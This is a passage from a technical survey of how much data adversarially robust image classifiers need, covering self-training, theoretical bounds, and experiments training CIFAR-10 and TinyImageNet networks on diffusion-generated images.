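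Their method is self-training. One averages the n₀ labelled examples to get a first classifier, which is accurate but not robust. This classifier labels a large number of new points, and one then averages those points with the labels it gave them. Many of these labels are wrong, but that does little harm. If yᵢ is the true label of point i, ỹᵢ the label from the first classifier and ξᵢ the noise in the point, the final vector is

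$$\hat w=\Big(\frac{1}{\tilde n}\sum_i \tilde y_i y_i\Big)\theta^\star+\frac{1}{\tilde n}\sum_i\tilde y_i\,\xi_i$$

The bracket is the share of correct labels minus the share of wrong ones. If two thirds are correct, it equals one third. Wrong labels shorten the signal without changing its direction, and the length of ŵ does not affect the classifier's decisions. The noise term shrinks as the number of points ñ grows. In the proofs, making it small enough takes 72 times as many points as with correct labels, a factor that does not grow with d. In this model, then, none of the extra examples that robustness requires has to be labelled.

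Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, proved a similar result for the original version of the model, where one labelled example and about ε²√d unlabelled ones suffice. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, also needed only one label, using a procedure based on principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the points vary most. According to Carmon and colleagues, the fourth paper, by Najafi and colleagues, instead replaced each guessed label with a weighted mixture of labels that depended on the loss under attack, and tested the method on datasets with some of the labels removed.

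Self-training also worked on real images. Carmon and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise the ten CIFAR-10 classes and reject everything else, then used it to select 500,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the source of CIFAR-10. They labelled these images with an ordinary WRN-28-10 and trained another WRN-28-10 on them and CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, using the TRADES loss. It reached 62.5% robust accuracy under their strongest PGD attack, compared with 55.4% for the published TRADES network, and clean accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.7%. With 100,000 extra images the gain was roughly half as large, which suggests diminishing returns. Carmon and colleagues warn, however, that problems with tuning make the trend hard to judge.

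SVHN allowed a more direct test of how much correct labels matter, because its 531,000 extra training images come with them. At a perturbation budget of 4/255, a network trained on the 73,000 core images reached 75.3% robust accuracy. Adding the extra images with guessed labels raised this to 86.0%, and using the true labels gave 86.4%, so nearly all of the 11-point gain came from the images rather than from having correct labels.

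Uesato and colleagues found a similar result on CIFAR-10 by hiding labels. With only 4,000 labelled images, robust accuracy was 32.5% under a 20-step attack. Adding 32,000 unlabelled images raised it to 54.1%, and adding the same images with labels raised it to 55.5%. They also labelled images using classifiers with error rates from 7% to 48%. Robust accuracy hardly changed when up to 23% of the labels were wrong, and even at 48% the network beat the best one trained without the extra images by 6.3 points. They think the extra images mainly make the network's output more stable around each image, which, as in TRADES, does not require a correct label.

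Gowal and colleagues later applied the same procedure to generated images, labelling them with a non-robust classifier. These theorems, however, assume that the unlabelled points are fresh samples from the true distribution, and samples from a generator that has seen only the original training set may not be able to replace them.

### Whether CIFAR-10 is such a distribution

The gain from 500,000 images fits the Gaussian model, in which robust learning needs more samples than standard learning. But the gain comes from a single training method, so it would also fit a distribution where the best possible learner needs no extra samples. A lower bound proves a gap only in the model it assumes, and extending it to photographs requires an argument that photographs resemble that model in the relevant way. Schmidt and colleagues point out that a more complicated distribution is also hard to learn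 robustly if it can simulate the Gaussian model, but nobody has shown this for CIFAR-10.

They also give two reasons the bound might not apply to real images. The noise might be much smaller, relative to the signal, than the model assumes, or a learner might have prior information about the right answer. The lower bound applies to algorithms that must work for most possible values of θ\*, whereas an image classifier only has to work for images. Convolutional layers already build in some knowledge of images, and the thresholding layer on MNIST shows that such knowledge can reduce the number of samples needed.

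The version of the theorem by Carmon and colleagues can be roughly checked against CIFAR-10. It has a gap only if d is much larger than n₀/ε⁴, where ε is less than ½. With d = 3,072, n₀ would have to be well below 192. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary classifiers that Uesato and colleagues trained still got 48% of images wrong after 500 examples and 7% after 20,000. Taken literally, this means CIFAR-10 has too few pixels, and is too hard even without an attacker, for the theorem to predict a large gap. The comparison is loose, because a ten-class problem with photographs is not a pair of Gaussians and nobody knows what value of ε corresponds to 8/255. But the theorem is weaker support for a shortage of samples on CIFAR-10 than its frequent citation suggests.

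### When more data does not help

Adding unlabelled data can also lower robust accuracy. Uesato and colleagues ranked Tiny Images by how confidently a classifier assigned them to a CIFAR-10 class, and trained the same network with the top 100,000, 200,000 or 500,000. Under the strongest attack they used, robust accuracy was 52.64%, 53.35% and 48.99%. Clean accuracy also fell, from 85.85% with 200,000 images to 78.34% with 500,000. They attribute the drop to images that don't belong to any of the ten classes. Carmon and colleagues gained seven points with 500,000 images from the same collection, so the choice of images and the training method evidently matter as much as the number of images.

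The networks of Uesato and colleagues were also too small for the larger training sets and had low robust accuracy even on their training images. With 200,000 extra images, increasing the depth from 34 to 106 layers raised robust accuracy from 53.35% to 56.30%. The published TRADES network scored 52.58% under the same attack without any extra images, so at the same depth of 34 layers, the extra images had added less than one point.

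Carmon and colleagues analysed how irrelevant images affect self-training in their Gaussian model. Self-training still succeeds with enough unlabelled points, but if only a share α of them carries any signal, the number of relevant points needed grows by a factor of 1/α. If half of the points are irrelevant, self-training needs twice as many relevant points, and so four times as many points in total.

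Other results concern data without such defects. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) proved that, in Gaussian and Bernoulli models under ℓ∞ attacks, more training data can widen the gap between adversarially trained and ordinary classifiers, and identified when further data begins to narrow it again. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (Min and colleagues, 2020) found that more data can help an adversarially trained model, hurt it, or produce double descent, in which the error falls, rises and then falls again.

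Chen and colleagues study the gap between robust and ordinary models in error on unperturbed test data, so their results don't contradict those of Schmidt and colleagues. More training data can widen this gap. Suppose that the two class centres are so close in some coordinate that an attacker can move a point from one to the other. That coordinate is useful on clean data but worthless under attack. With few examples, noise can make its signal look larger than it is, so adversarial training keeps it. With more examples, adversarial training drops the coordinate, which lowers clean accuracy, though robust accuracy may still improve. The results show that one can't count on extra data to close the gap. On CIFAR-10, however, clean accuracy has mostly risen along with robust accuracy as researchers added images.

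### Bounds that hold for every distribution

Another branch of theory concerns how many samples a learner needs to do almost as well as the best classifier in a fixed class, whatever the data distribution. For ordinary learning, this number is proportional to the VC dimension v, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data* (2020) extended the gap of Schmidt and colleagues to a broader family of Gaussian distributions, but whether robustness also raises the number needed in this worst-case setting remained open until 2026.

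In 2019 Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro constructed a class of VC dimension 1 in which no learner that must output a classifier from the class can succeed, however many samples it gets. Learners without this restriction could succeed, but the known bounds on the number of samples were exponential in the VC dimension, as Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2025) noted in *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance*. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) attributes the difficulty to the requirement that a classifier resist every perturbation. It constructs a class for which the number of samples needed can fall to that of ordinary learning if the classifier may fail on a small share of the perturbations.

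Two papers from the late summer of 2026 show that the requirement is low even when the classifier must resist all perturbations. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, and, independently, Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, proved that a robust error of at most η, with probability 1 − p, takes

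$$m=O\!\left(\frac{v+\log(1/p)}{\eta}\right)$$

samples if some classifier in the class has no robust error at all. Apart from a constant factor, ordinary learning needs the same number. Hanneke and Shaeiri also proved the matching result without the assumption of a perfect classifier, with η² in place of η.

Both methods use bagging, an old technique that trains many classifiers on random parts of the data and lets them vote. Hanneke and Shaeiri keep each example with probability ½, find the classifier in the class with the lowest robust error on the examples kept, and repeat this for every possible subset. Each classifier may be vulnerable at almost every new point, but they tend to be vulnerable to different perturbations. To defeat the vote, an attacker must find one perturbation that fools at least half of them. The proof is a counting argument. If the vote often failed on examples left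 out of training, one could tell from each classifier's errors which examples it had not seen. But a class of small VC dimension can produce far fewer error patterns than there are subsets of examples, so such failures must be rare.

The textbook version of adversarial training chooses the single classifier with the lowest robust error on the training data. In the 2019 construction, this method fails however many samples it gets, while a vote among classifiers chosen in the same way succeeds with few. Voting takes more computation, however. Montasser proved that, for some classes, any method that relies on such classifiers has to train as many as 2^{v+1} − 1 of them, and can fail with fewer regardless of the number of samples.

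The new bounds are consistent with the Gaussian lower bound. Linear classifiers on d coordinates have a VC dimension of about d, so in the worst case they need on the order of d examples, with or without an attacker. The Gaussian model is unusually easy for ordinary learning and needs only one example for clean accuracy. Robust accuracy requires about √d examples, which is still far below the worst case.

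The worst-case bound has little direct use for deep networks. A network that can fit arbitrary labels on 50,000 images has a VC dimension of at least 50,000, so the bound guarantees nothing from a training set of that size. Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest that voting among adversarially trained networks might reduce robust overfitting, but their paper contains no experiments.

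## What images from a generator trained on the same data can add

However many images a generator produces, information theory limits what they can contain if it has learned only from CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images.

### The information argument

Let S be the training set and Ŝ the generated images. If S is all that the generator ever learns about the true distribution 𝒟, then Ŝ depends only on S and on random numbers, such as the noise from which sampling starts. For a chain of this kind, the data-processing inequality gives

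$$I(\mathcal{D};\hat S)\le I(\mathcal{D};S)\qquad\text{and}\qquad I(\mathcal{D};S,\hat S)=I(\mathcal{D};S)$$

Here I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The equality matters more in practice because training usually uses both real and generated images. Adding 100 million generated images to the 50,000 real ones provides no more information about 𝒟. Xing, Song and Cheng start from the same observation in *Why Do Artificially Generated Data Help Adversarial Robustness?* and ask why robustness improves anyway.

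A learner that already uses its data well gains nothing from a generator trained on the same data. In the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues, let w be the average of the labelled examples, and let a generator sample new points of class y around yw. The average of m generated points is w plus noise that shrinks as m grows, so a learner that averages its data just gets w again. On CIFAR-10, however, generated images raise robust accuracy by many points. The 50,000 training images must therefore have contained enough information to reach the higher accuracy, and adversarial training alone must have left some of it unused.

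This doesn't conflict with the inequality, which limits the amount of information, not how easy it is to use. A book's index only repeats what is in the book, but it saves the reader work. Generated images could similarly help a network of limited size that is trained by gradient descent for a limited time.

### Knowledge that enters by other routes

The argument assumes that the generator's information about 𝒟 comes only from S, which is not strictly true, because people designed diffusion models knowing what photographs look like. If K is the knowledge built into the design, the bound becomes I(𝒟; Ŝ) ≤ I(𝒟; S, K), and the right-hand side can be larger than I(𝒟; S). The classifier's design also contains knowledge about images, but not necessarily the same knowledge.

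Tuning the generator can also add information from outside the training data, though probably not much. Wang and colleagues tried eight numbers of sampling steps and chose 20, which gave the lowest FID and the best accuracy on the test images. A choice among eight options can convey at most three bits, and every setting from 15 to 40 steps gave a robust accuracy within about 0.3 points of the best. Choosing a generator by FID, as Gowal and colleagues did when training their BigGAN, also brings in a little information from other photographs, because FID uses an Inception network trained on ImageNet.

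The architecture's contribution is harder to measure in bits. Wang and colleagues used EDM successfully on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. They took the CIFAR-10 model from EDM's developers and trained the other two themselves, each only on its own dataset. The design's assumptions about images therefore can't be specific to CIFAR-10's ten classes.

The labelling network could also contribute prior knowledge. Gowal and colleagues trained their labeller on only the same 50,000 images, so its labels add no outside information beyond the assumptions built into its design. But it was almost ten points more accurate on clean test images than the robust WRN-28-10 trained with its labels, which reached 85.97%. The labels may therefore carry information that ordinary training extracts more easily than adversarial training does. Wang and colleagues needed no labeller, so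 a classifier could have contributed prior knowledge only where they used one to select images.

Prior knowledge also affects what sample complexity can mean. A learner that already contained the right classifier would need no samples, so a minimum over all learners is only meaningful if the learners must succeed on a whole family of distributions. They need fewer samples when that family is narrower. The gains show that 50,000 images, together with fairly general assumptions about images, are enough for the accuracies reached so far, about 75% in the best reported case. The gains are therefore evidence about the sample complexity of one learner, adversarial training without a generator, but they give only an upper limit on the sample complexity of the problem at those accuracies.

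### Blurry images from a simple generator

Gowal and colleagues also tried a generator with hardly any built-in knowledge of images. For each class, they used principal component analysis to reduce each of the 5,000 training images to 200 numbers, fitted a Gaussian to those numbers, and converted samples from it back into images. Each sample is in effect the average image of its class plus a random mixture of 200 patterns, with each pattern varying as much as it does in the training images. The results are extremely blurry, with an FID of 117.62 compared with 3.15 for the DDPM images.

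They made a million of these images and trained a WRN-28-10 on mixtures of real and blurry ones. With 80% real images, robust accuracy rose by 0.93 points, from 54.44% to 55.37%. That gain is more than twice the ±0.39-point variation across ten runs without generated images. Picking the best of several mixtures slightly overstates the gain, but every mixture with 50% to 90% real images improved on the baseline.

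This experiment suggests that the old images contain unused information, since the generator uses only averages and correlations from the training set. But the labels came from the same WRN-28-10 that labelled the DDPM images, so the pipeline as a whole still draws on more detailed information about images. Some of the gain may come from learning how an accurate classifier responds to a million unfamiliar patterns.

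The gain is also only about a seventh of the 6.29 points that DDPM images gave the same network. The rest of that larger gain could come from DDPM's better use of the training images, from assumptions in its design, or both. CutMix is stronger evidence of unused information because it raised the same network by about three points without a generator or labeller. But it also assumes that a piece of a picture is still evidence of the picture's class.

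### Conditions under which generated images are enough

Gowal and colleagues explain the blurry images with a set of sufficient conditions, extending an earlier version by Rebuffi and colleagues. They compare training on 𝒟 with the true labels to training on the generator's distribution 𝒟̂ with the labeller's labels. If the labeller is right about every realistic image, and 𝒟̂ gives realistic images exactly the same probabilities as 𝒟, then the two training problems are identical and have the same solution for a network of any size.

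For a network of unlimited size, the generator doesn't have to be that accurate. The labeller must still be right about every realistic image, but two weaker conditions replace the exact match of distributions:

- **Coverage:** the generator has some chance of producing images in every region of realistic images.
- **No adversarial samples:** the generator never produces an image that lies within the budget of a realistic image but gets a different label from the labeller.

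The proof assumes that the generated images include no adversarial ones. No two labels then conflict within the perturbation budget around a realistic image, so a large enough network can reach zero robust error on the generated images. Because these cover all realistic images, the robust error on realistic images must also be zero. Gowal and colleagues argue that random sampling rarely produces adversarial images, since even strong attacks that can only query a network need thousands of queries to find one.

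But the Gaussian generator doesn't strictly meet these conditions. It can only mix 200 patterns per class, so it can't produce most real photographs, which contain finer detail. The conditions make it plausible that a crude generator can help a large network, but they don't predict a gain of 0.93 points. They also assume an endless supply of generated images and a perfect labeller, and they don't specify how many real images it takes to obtain that labeller, so the number of samples robust learning needs remains an open question.

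To test the conditions, Gowal and colleagues treated BigGAN's images as the "true" distribution, since they could sample from it freely. They trained networks on mixtures of BigGAN images and blurry Gaussian ones, and tested them on 10,000 new BigGAN images. As the share of BigGAN images rose, networks of every size approached zero robust error. In another experiment, they kept the share at 1% and varied how many of the ten classes the BigGAN images covered. When the images covered all ten, a WRN-70-16 scored 17.37 points higher than a much smaller ResNet-18, which suggests that a large network can learn a lot from a small share of realistic images.

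These tests give limited evidence about photographs, because BigGAN images are far easier to classify. A WRN-28-10 trained only on BigGAN images reached about 95% robust accuracy on new BigGAN images but only 43.34% on the CIFAR-10 test set. For DDPM images, the figures were about 64% and 58.43%. Accuracy on the generator's own images is therefore a poor guide to accuracy on real images unless the two distributions are close.

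### How the distance between distributions limits robustness

Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, proved a bound on how much robustness can be lost in moving from generated to real images. They measure the robustness of a classifier h by the average distance d from an image to the nearest point that h misclassifies:

$$\mathrm{Rob}(h,\mathcal{D})=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\inf_{h(x')\ne y} d(x,x')\Big]$$

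An image that h already gets wrong has a distance of zero. For a classifier trained on a set Ŝ of generated images, robustness on real images is at least

$$\mathrm{Rob}(h,\hat S)-\big|\mathrm{Rob}(h,\hat{\mathcal{D}})-\mathrm{Rob}(h,\hat S)\big|-\big|\mathrm{Rob}(h,\mathcal{D})-\mathrm{Rob}(h,\hat{\mathcal{D}})\big|$$

Robustness on real images equals robustness on the training images, minus the drop on new images from the same generator, minus the further drop on real images. Sehwag and colleagues proved that this further drop is never larger than the conditional Wasserstein distance between 𝒟 and 𝒟̂. This distance can be pictured as the smallest average distance possible between paired images when every real image is paired with a generated image of the same class.

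The proof uses only the triangle inequality. Suppose a generated horse is 10/255 away from the nearest misclassified point, and the real horse paired with it is 3/255 away from the generated one. The misclassified point is then at most 13/255 from the real horse. No misclassified point can be less than 7/255 from the real horse, because it would then be less than 10/255 from the generated one. Averaging over all pairs gives the bound, which holds for every classifier as long as both distributions contain the classes in equal proportions.

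Sampling more images from the same generator reduces the loss on new generated images but does not reduce the distance between 𝒟̂ and 𝒟. The gains should therefore shrink and level off unless the generator improves, which matches the pattern in the benchmark record. If 50,000 real images are too few to determine 𝒟 well enough, the generator will have errors that no number of generated images can correct.

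The bound is weak as a numerical guarantee. An average distance of 8/255 could mean that half of the images withstand changes of up to 16/255 and the other half are already misclassified, so the average doesn't determine robust accuracy at a fixed budget. Two different pictures of horses also tend to differ by much more than 8/255 in at least one pixel value. Sehwag and colleagues acknowledge that the Wasserstein distance is hard to estimate from samples.

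They therefore proposed ARC as a substitute. To compute it, they train a network to tell real images from generated ones while an attacker perturbs both, and repeat this with larger and larger perturbation budgets. ARC is the area between the network's accuracy, plotted against the budget, and the 50% it would get by guessing. If small perturbations make real and generated images indistinguishable, ARC is small. ARC is never more than a quarter of the Wasserstein distance, so a large ARC proves that the distributions are far apart, but a small one doesn't prove that they are close.

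Sehwag and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on a million images from each of seven generators and tested it on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy ranged from 32.4% to 53.1%. ARC correctly ranked all seven generators by robust accuracy, while FID was off by 1.7 places on average. DDPM, the only diffusion model among them, had both the lowest ARC and the highest accuracy. Without perturbations, even a four-layer network could distinguish any generator's images from real ones almost perfectly. None of these generators reproduced 𝒟 exactly, so generated images can be useful without an exact match.

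The same experiment supports the information argument. A ResNet-18 trained on the 50,000 real images reached 48.7%, 4.4 points less than with DDPM images alone. The WRN-28-10 of Gowal and colleagues also did about four points better with DDPM images alone than with real images alone. In both cases, the generator's images were better training data than the real images used to train the generator.

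### Why knowledge of the images matters more under attack

Xing and colleagues studied a much simpler setting, mainly linear and logistic regression under ℓ2 attacks, where they could separate the sources of error. In their linear example, the inputs have a Gaussian distribution with covariance matrix Σ, and the output is θ₀ᵀx plus noise. The best model for clean data is θ₀, whatever Σ is. Under an attack of strength ε, the best model is

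$$\theta_\varepsilon=(I+\lambda_\varepsilon\Sigma^{-1})^{-1}\theta_0$$

for some positive number λ_ε. If the coordinates are uncorrelated, this multiplies each coefficient of θ₀ by σ²/(σ² + λ_ε), where σ² is the variance of that coordinate. With λ_ε = 1, a coordinate with variance 9 keeps 90% of its coefficient and one with variance ¼ keeps only 20%. An attacker can easily swamp a coordinate that varies little, so a robust model should rely on it less.

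A robust learner therefore has to estimate how the inputs are distributed, as well as how they relate to the labels. Xing and colleagues proved a lower bound that holds for every learner and is proportional to the larger of two errors, one from estimating θ₀ and one from estimating Σ. The second is multiplied by ε², so it disappears when there is no attack. Unlabelled inputs help estimate Σ, which explains why they can matter more for robust accuracy than for clean accuracy.

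A generator trained on the same inputs can't improve the estimate of Σ unless it adds an assumption. For example, if 3,072 coordinates are known to be uncorrelated, one has to estimate only their 3,072 variances instead of about 4.7 million variances and covariances. Plain adversarial training has no obvious way to use this knowledge, but a generator can be built to produce samples that reflect it. In the theory of Xing and colleagues, such prior knowledge is central to how a generator trained on the same data can help, and the same may well be true of diffusion models.

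They also divide the error of training with generated data into a part from wrong labels and a part from the generator. Wrong labels matter less under attack because the robust loss depends more on the model being trained than on the model that supplied the labels. In the clean version of their linear setting, training on unlimited inputs labelled by the first model reproduces that model. The generator's part includes a squared systematic error multiplied by the square of the share of generated data. A 20% share leaves 4% of that squared error, while a 50% share leaves 25%. This fits the result for the blurry images, which worked best when they made up 20% of the mixture.

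The main theorem assumes that the generator is independent of the real training data, but the generators used on CIFAR-10 are not. Xing and colleagues note that a generator trained on the same data needs separate analysis, and they work through one example. In *Adversarial Training in High-Dimensional Regression*, Xing later extended the theory to two-layer networks, which are still very different from the networks in the benchmark record.

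### Old and new information on TinyImageNet

TinyImageNet allows a comparison between a generator trained only on the training set and one trained on more data. Its 100,000 training images are 64 by 64 pixels, fall into 200 classes, and all come from the larger ImageNet. Wang and colleagues trained one EDM on TinyImageNet alone and used another, already trained on all of ImageNet, to generate images of the same 200 classes. The table shows their results and those of Gowal and colleagues, all for a WRN-28-10 and a budget of 8/255. Each generator supplied a million images.

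| Source | Generator | Generator's training data | Share of real images | Epochs | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues | none | none | 100% | 400 | 51.56% | 21.56% |
| Wang and colleagues | EDM | TinyImageNet | 40% | 400 | 53.62% | 23.40% |
| Gowal and colleagues | DDPM | ImageNet | 30% | 800 | 60.95% | 26.66% |
| Wang and colleagues | EDM | ImageNet | 20% | 400 | 65.19% | 31.30% |

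The obvious interpretation is that better use of the old images gave 1.84 points and new information from ImageNet gave another 7.90. If so, about four fifths of the total gain required photographs outside the training set. That would be very different from CIFAR-10, where generators trained on the same data closed the whole gap to training with additional real images.

The split is uncertain because the baseline comes from another research group, so the 1.84 points include any differences in how the two groups trained their networks. The two EDM runs use the same network, batch size and number of epochs, but different proportions of real images. That difference probably explains little of the 7.90 points, because on CIFAR-10, lowering the proportion from 30% to 20% changed robust accuracy by at most 0.2 points.

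Generator quality is a more serious problem. Wang and colleagues report no FID for either TinyImageNet generator, so the one trained on ImageNet may have been better for reasons other than its data, such as longer training or more careful tuning. Even the two generators that were both trained on ImageNet differ by 4.64 points, and the better result came from half as many epochs. This difference is two and a half times the gain attributed to better use of the old images.

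Results on CIFAR-100, which also has only 500 training images per class, give another reason to doubt that 1.84 points is the most a generator could add on TinyImageNet. Gowal and colleagues' figures imply a robust accuracy of 28.33% for a WRN-28-10 without generated images, and Wang and colleagues reached 35.65% with a million images from an EDM trained on CIFAR-100 alone. This gain of about seven points is four times the gain on TinyImageNet, though both gains compare networks from different groups. The CIFAR-100 generator had an FID of 2.09, so the TinyImageNet generator may have been worse.

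The result with ImageNet could also be too favourable. Since TinyImageNet is part of ImageNet, the generator may have trained on some of the test images, and Wang and colleagues do not report checking for this. Even without this overlap, it had seen other photographs of the same classes, which gave it new information. The 31.30% therefore doesn't show whether 100,000 images are enough for that accuracy. A better test would train the same generator design on random subsets of ImageNet of different sizes, with equal computation and no test images, and then train classifiers on equal numbers of generated images.

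## Controlled experiments on number, quality and training length

Unlike the benchmark results, several series of experiments by Wang and colleagues change mainly one setting at a time. Most use images from EDM and the WRN-28-10, the smaller of their two networks. They ran most settings only once, because training this network for 2,400 epochs takes nearly six days on four GPUs. Five repeats of one setting varied by about 0.12 points, so a difference of 0.2 points between two runs means little.

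### More images at a fixed training length

In one series of experiments, every run lasted 400 epochs with 30% real images in each batch, and only the pool of generated images grew. The table gives AutoAttack results at the epoch with the best validation score and at the last epoch. The second column is calculated from the training length and the size of the pool.

| Generated images | Average uses of each | Best epoch | Robust, best epoch | Robust, last epoch |
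|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 91 | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 50,000 | 280 | 171 | 55.71% | 48.85% |
| 100,000 | 140 | 274 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 200,000 | 70 | 365 | 59.91% | 59.11% |
| 500,000 | 28 | 395 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 14 | 394 | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 5 million | 2.8 | 395 | 64.05% | 64.05% |
| 10 million | 1.4 | 396 | 64.19% | 64.28% |
| 20 million | 0.7 | 399 | 64.27% | 64.16% |
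| 50 million | 0.28 | 395 | 64.53% | 64.51% |

Robust overfitting is a fall in robust accuracy on test images late in training. The fall is nine points without generated images and less than one point with 200,000 of them, and it disappears with 500,000. Robust accuracy at the best epoch rises by 8.4 points over the same range, so the images do more than replace early stopping.

Each real image is used 120 times in every run that includes generated images. In the run without them, overfitting had set in after about 90 passes through the real images. Repeating the real images 120 times is therefore harmless if enough other images are mixed in.

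Returns are small beyond 500,000 images. Going from 100,000 to 1 million adds 4.5 points, from 1 million to 10 million adds 0.8, and a further fivefold increase adds 0.3. The runs also switch from filtered to unfiltered images between 1 million and 5 million, so they do not show whether filtering helped or hurt.

### How many images a run can use

At 35,000 generated images per epoch, a run of 400 epochs draws 14 million images, so at least 36 million of a 50-million pool go unused. If each batch is an independent random draw, pools of 10, 20 and 50 million supply about 7.5, 10 and 12 million different images, so a fivefold increase in the pool gives only a 1.6-fold increase in the images used. Even an unlimited pool would supply only 14 million. The last part of the plateau therefore results from the limited number of draws.

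But robust accuracy levels off well before the pool exceeds the number of images a run can draw. Increasing the pool from 1 million to 10 million images reduces the average number of times each image is used from 14 to 1.4, yet barely improves robust accuracy. Within 400 epochs, then, an image the network has already trained on a dozen times is almost as useful as a new one.

A test of data augmentation also suggests that repeating images was not a serious problem. With a million generated images, Wang and colleagues tried five methods, including CutMix, that alter each image more heavily than the usual crops and flips. Robust accuracy was between 62.81% and 63.30% with these methods, compared with 63.35% with crops and flips. If repetition had been a serious problem, making the repeats look different would probably have helped at least a little.

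Wang and colleagues offer another explanation for the plateau, that a WRN-28-10 has too little capacity to use so many images. They also suggest that longer training could help.

### Longer training on the same images

The experiments on training length used a fixed pool of 20 million images and a batch size of 2,048, with the share of real images lowered to 20%. The same network reached 63.69% after 400 epochs, 65.66% after 800, 66.31% after 1,200 and 67.14% after 1,600. It gained little after that, reaching 67.22% after 2,000 epochs and 67.31% after 2,400. In every run the best epoch came close to the end.

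Limited capacity is unlikely to explain the plateau at 400 epochs, because the network improved from 64.5% to 67.3% just by training for longer. The short runs seem to have ended before the network had learned what it could from the images. Without generated images, doubling the training length from 400 to 800 epochs lowered the best robust accuracy from 54.57% to 53.13%.

At 1,600 epochs a run draws 64 million generated images, so the network can use most of a 50-million pool. That pool still gave no advantage over one of 20 million (67.17% compared with 67.14%), and this time a lack of draws can't explain the result. A pool of 5 million gave 66.34% at the same training length. The next table combines results from several parts of the paper.

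| Generated images | 400 epochs | 800 epochs | 1,600 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 54.37% | 53.13% | – |
| 1 million | 63.35% | 63.96% | – |
| 5 million | 64.05% | 65.40% | 66.34% |
| 20 million | 64.27% | 65.66% | 67.14% |
| 50 million | 64.53% | – | 67.17% |

The benefit of adding images depends on the training length, and vice versa. Increasing the pool from 5 million to 20 million images adds 0.2 points at 400 epochs and 0.8 points at 1,600. Doubling the length from 400 to 800 epochs adds 0.6 points with 1 million images and about 1.4 with 5 million. A test that increases one while keeping the other low will therefore understate the possible gain.

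Comparisons across a row are less reliable than comparisons within the first or last column, because the batch size also changes. It is 512 in the 400-epoch column and 2,048 in the 1,600-epoch column, while the 800-epoch column mixes 1,024 and 2,048. The effect of batch size is unclear. With 20 million images and 400 epochs, the smaller batch scored about 0.6 points higher, perhaps because it allows four times as many updates. But in a separate series with 5 million images, robust accuracy rose from 63.90% with batches of 128 to 65.50% with batches of 2,048. Batches of 512 scored 65.21% in that series, compared with 64.05% in the table for what looks like the same setting, so the runs in the separate series may have been longer.

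### Whether the network is too small

Limited capacity is a more plausible explanation for the results after 1,600 epochs. At that point, neither 30 million more images nor 800 more epochs improved the WRN-28-10 by more than 0.2 points. The much larger WRN-70-16 reached 70.69% on the same pool.

The larger network's lead also grew. It was 2.2 points with 1 million images and 400 epochs, and 3.5 points with 50 million images and the longest training that Wang and colleagues gave each network on that pool. On CIFAR-100 the lead grew from 3.0 to 3.8 points. This is consistent with the smaller network being unable to use all the images, but the larger network also trained for 25% longer on the 50 million images. A direct test would train the WRN-70-16 for a fixed length on pools of different sizes, but the paper does not include one.

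Earlier results from Gowal and colleagues fit the capacity explanation less well. They increased the number of images from the diffusion model DDPM from 1 million to 100 million and the training length from 400 to 2,000 epochs. The WRN-28-10 improved from 60.73% to 63.38% and the WRN-70-16 from 63.58% to 66.10%, so the larger network gained slightly less. One possible reason is that errors in the DDPM images limited both networks to a similar extent.

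Their pool of generated images was also larger than the run could use, because 2,000 epochs process 100 million images and some of those were real.

### Testing on new images from the generator

Gowal and colleagues trained networks only on generated images, varied the number of those images, and tested the networks on both real images and new ones from the generator. The results help to distinguish the effect of having too few generated images from the effect of a mismatch between generated and real ones. For both DDPM and BigGAN, robust accuracy generally rose with the number of training images.

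The network trained on BigGAN images classifies new BigGAN images almost perfectly, so most of its errors on real images come from the mismatch between the two. Generating more training images with BigGAN may therefore do little to improve its accuracy on real images.

For DDPM, the mismatch is the smaller problem. The network trained on DDPM images still failed on about 36% of new DDPM images under attack, six times the 5.74 points it lost when tested on real ones. More samples, longer training or a larger network might reduce those failures, but the test can't distinguish between these possibilities because it used one network and, as far as the paper reports, one training length.

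### Better images instead of more

Image quality is easier to isolate, because the same trained diffusion model can produce better or worse images depending on how it is sampled. Wang and colleagues made sets of a million EDM images using between 5 and 40 sampling steps. The WRN-28-10 reached 57.78% robust accuracy with the 5-step images (FID 35.54), 62.81% with 10 steps (FID 2.48) and 63.35% with 20 steps (FID 1.82).

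The model had learned the same things from the training images in each case, and only the sampling accuracy differed. Even the worst images raised robust accuracy by 3.4 points over early stopping alone. Judging by the earlier series, a million of these poor images improved robust accuracy more than 50,000 good ones (55.71%) but less than 100,000 good ones (58.85%).

Most of the improvement comes from avoiding very poor images. Reducing the FID from 35.54 to 2.48 added five points of robust accuracy, and reducing it further to 1.82 added half a point. From 15 to 40 steps, ordering the settings by FID gives almost the same ranking as ordering them by robust accuracy, but the scores are so close together that the match is partly luck.

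They found a similar pattern with an older diffusion model. Replacing its sampling method with the one developed for EDM reduced the FID from 10.06 to 2.98 in about the same computing time, and robust accuracy rose from 60.53% to 61.46%. Images from EDM's own two network designs had FIDs of 1.82 and 1.83 and gave almost the same accuracy.

A better FID does not always lead to higher robust accuracy. EDM can also generate images without being given a class, but a separate classifier then has to label them. At 20 steps, these unconditional images had an FID of 1.96 and gave 62.45% robust accuracy, while class-conditional images had a worse FID of 2.48 but gave 62.81%, which may be because their labels were better. Gowal and colleagues found a larger exception. StyleGAN2 images had a better FID than DDPM images (2.57 compared with 3.15) but gave the WRN-28-10 only 58.17%, compared with 60.73%.

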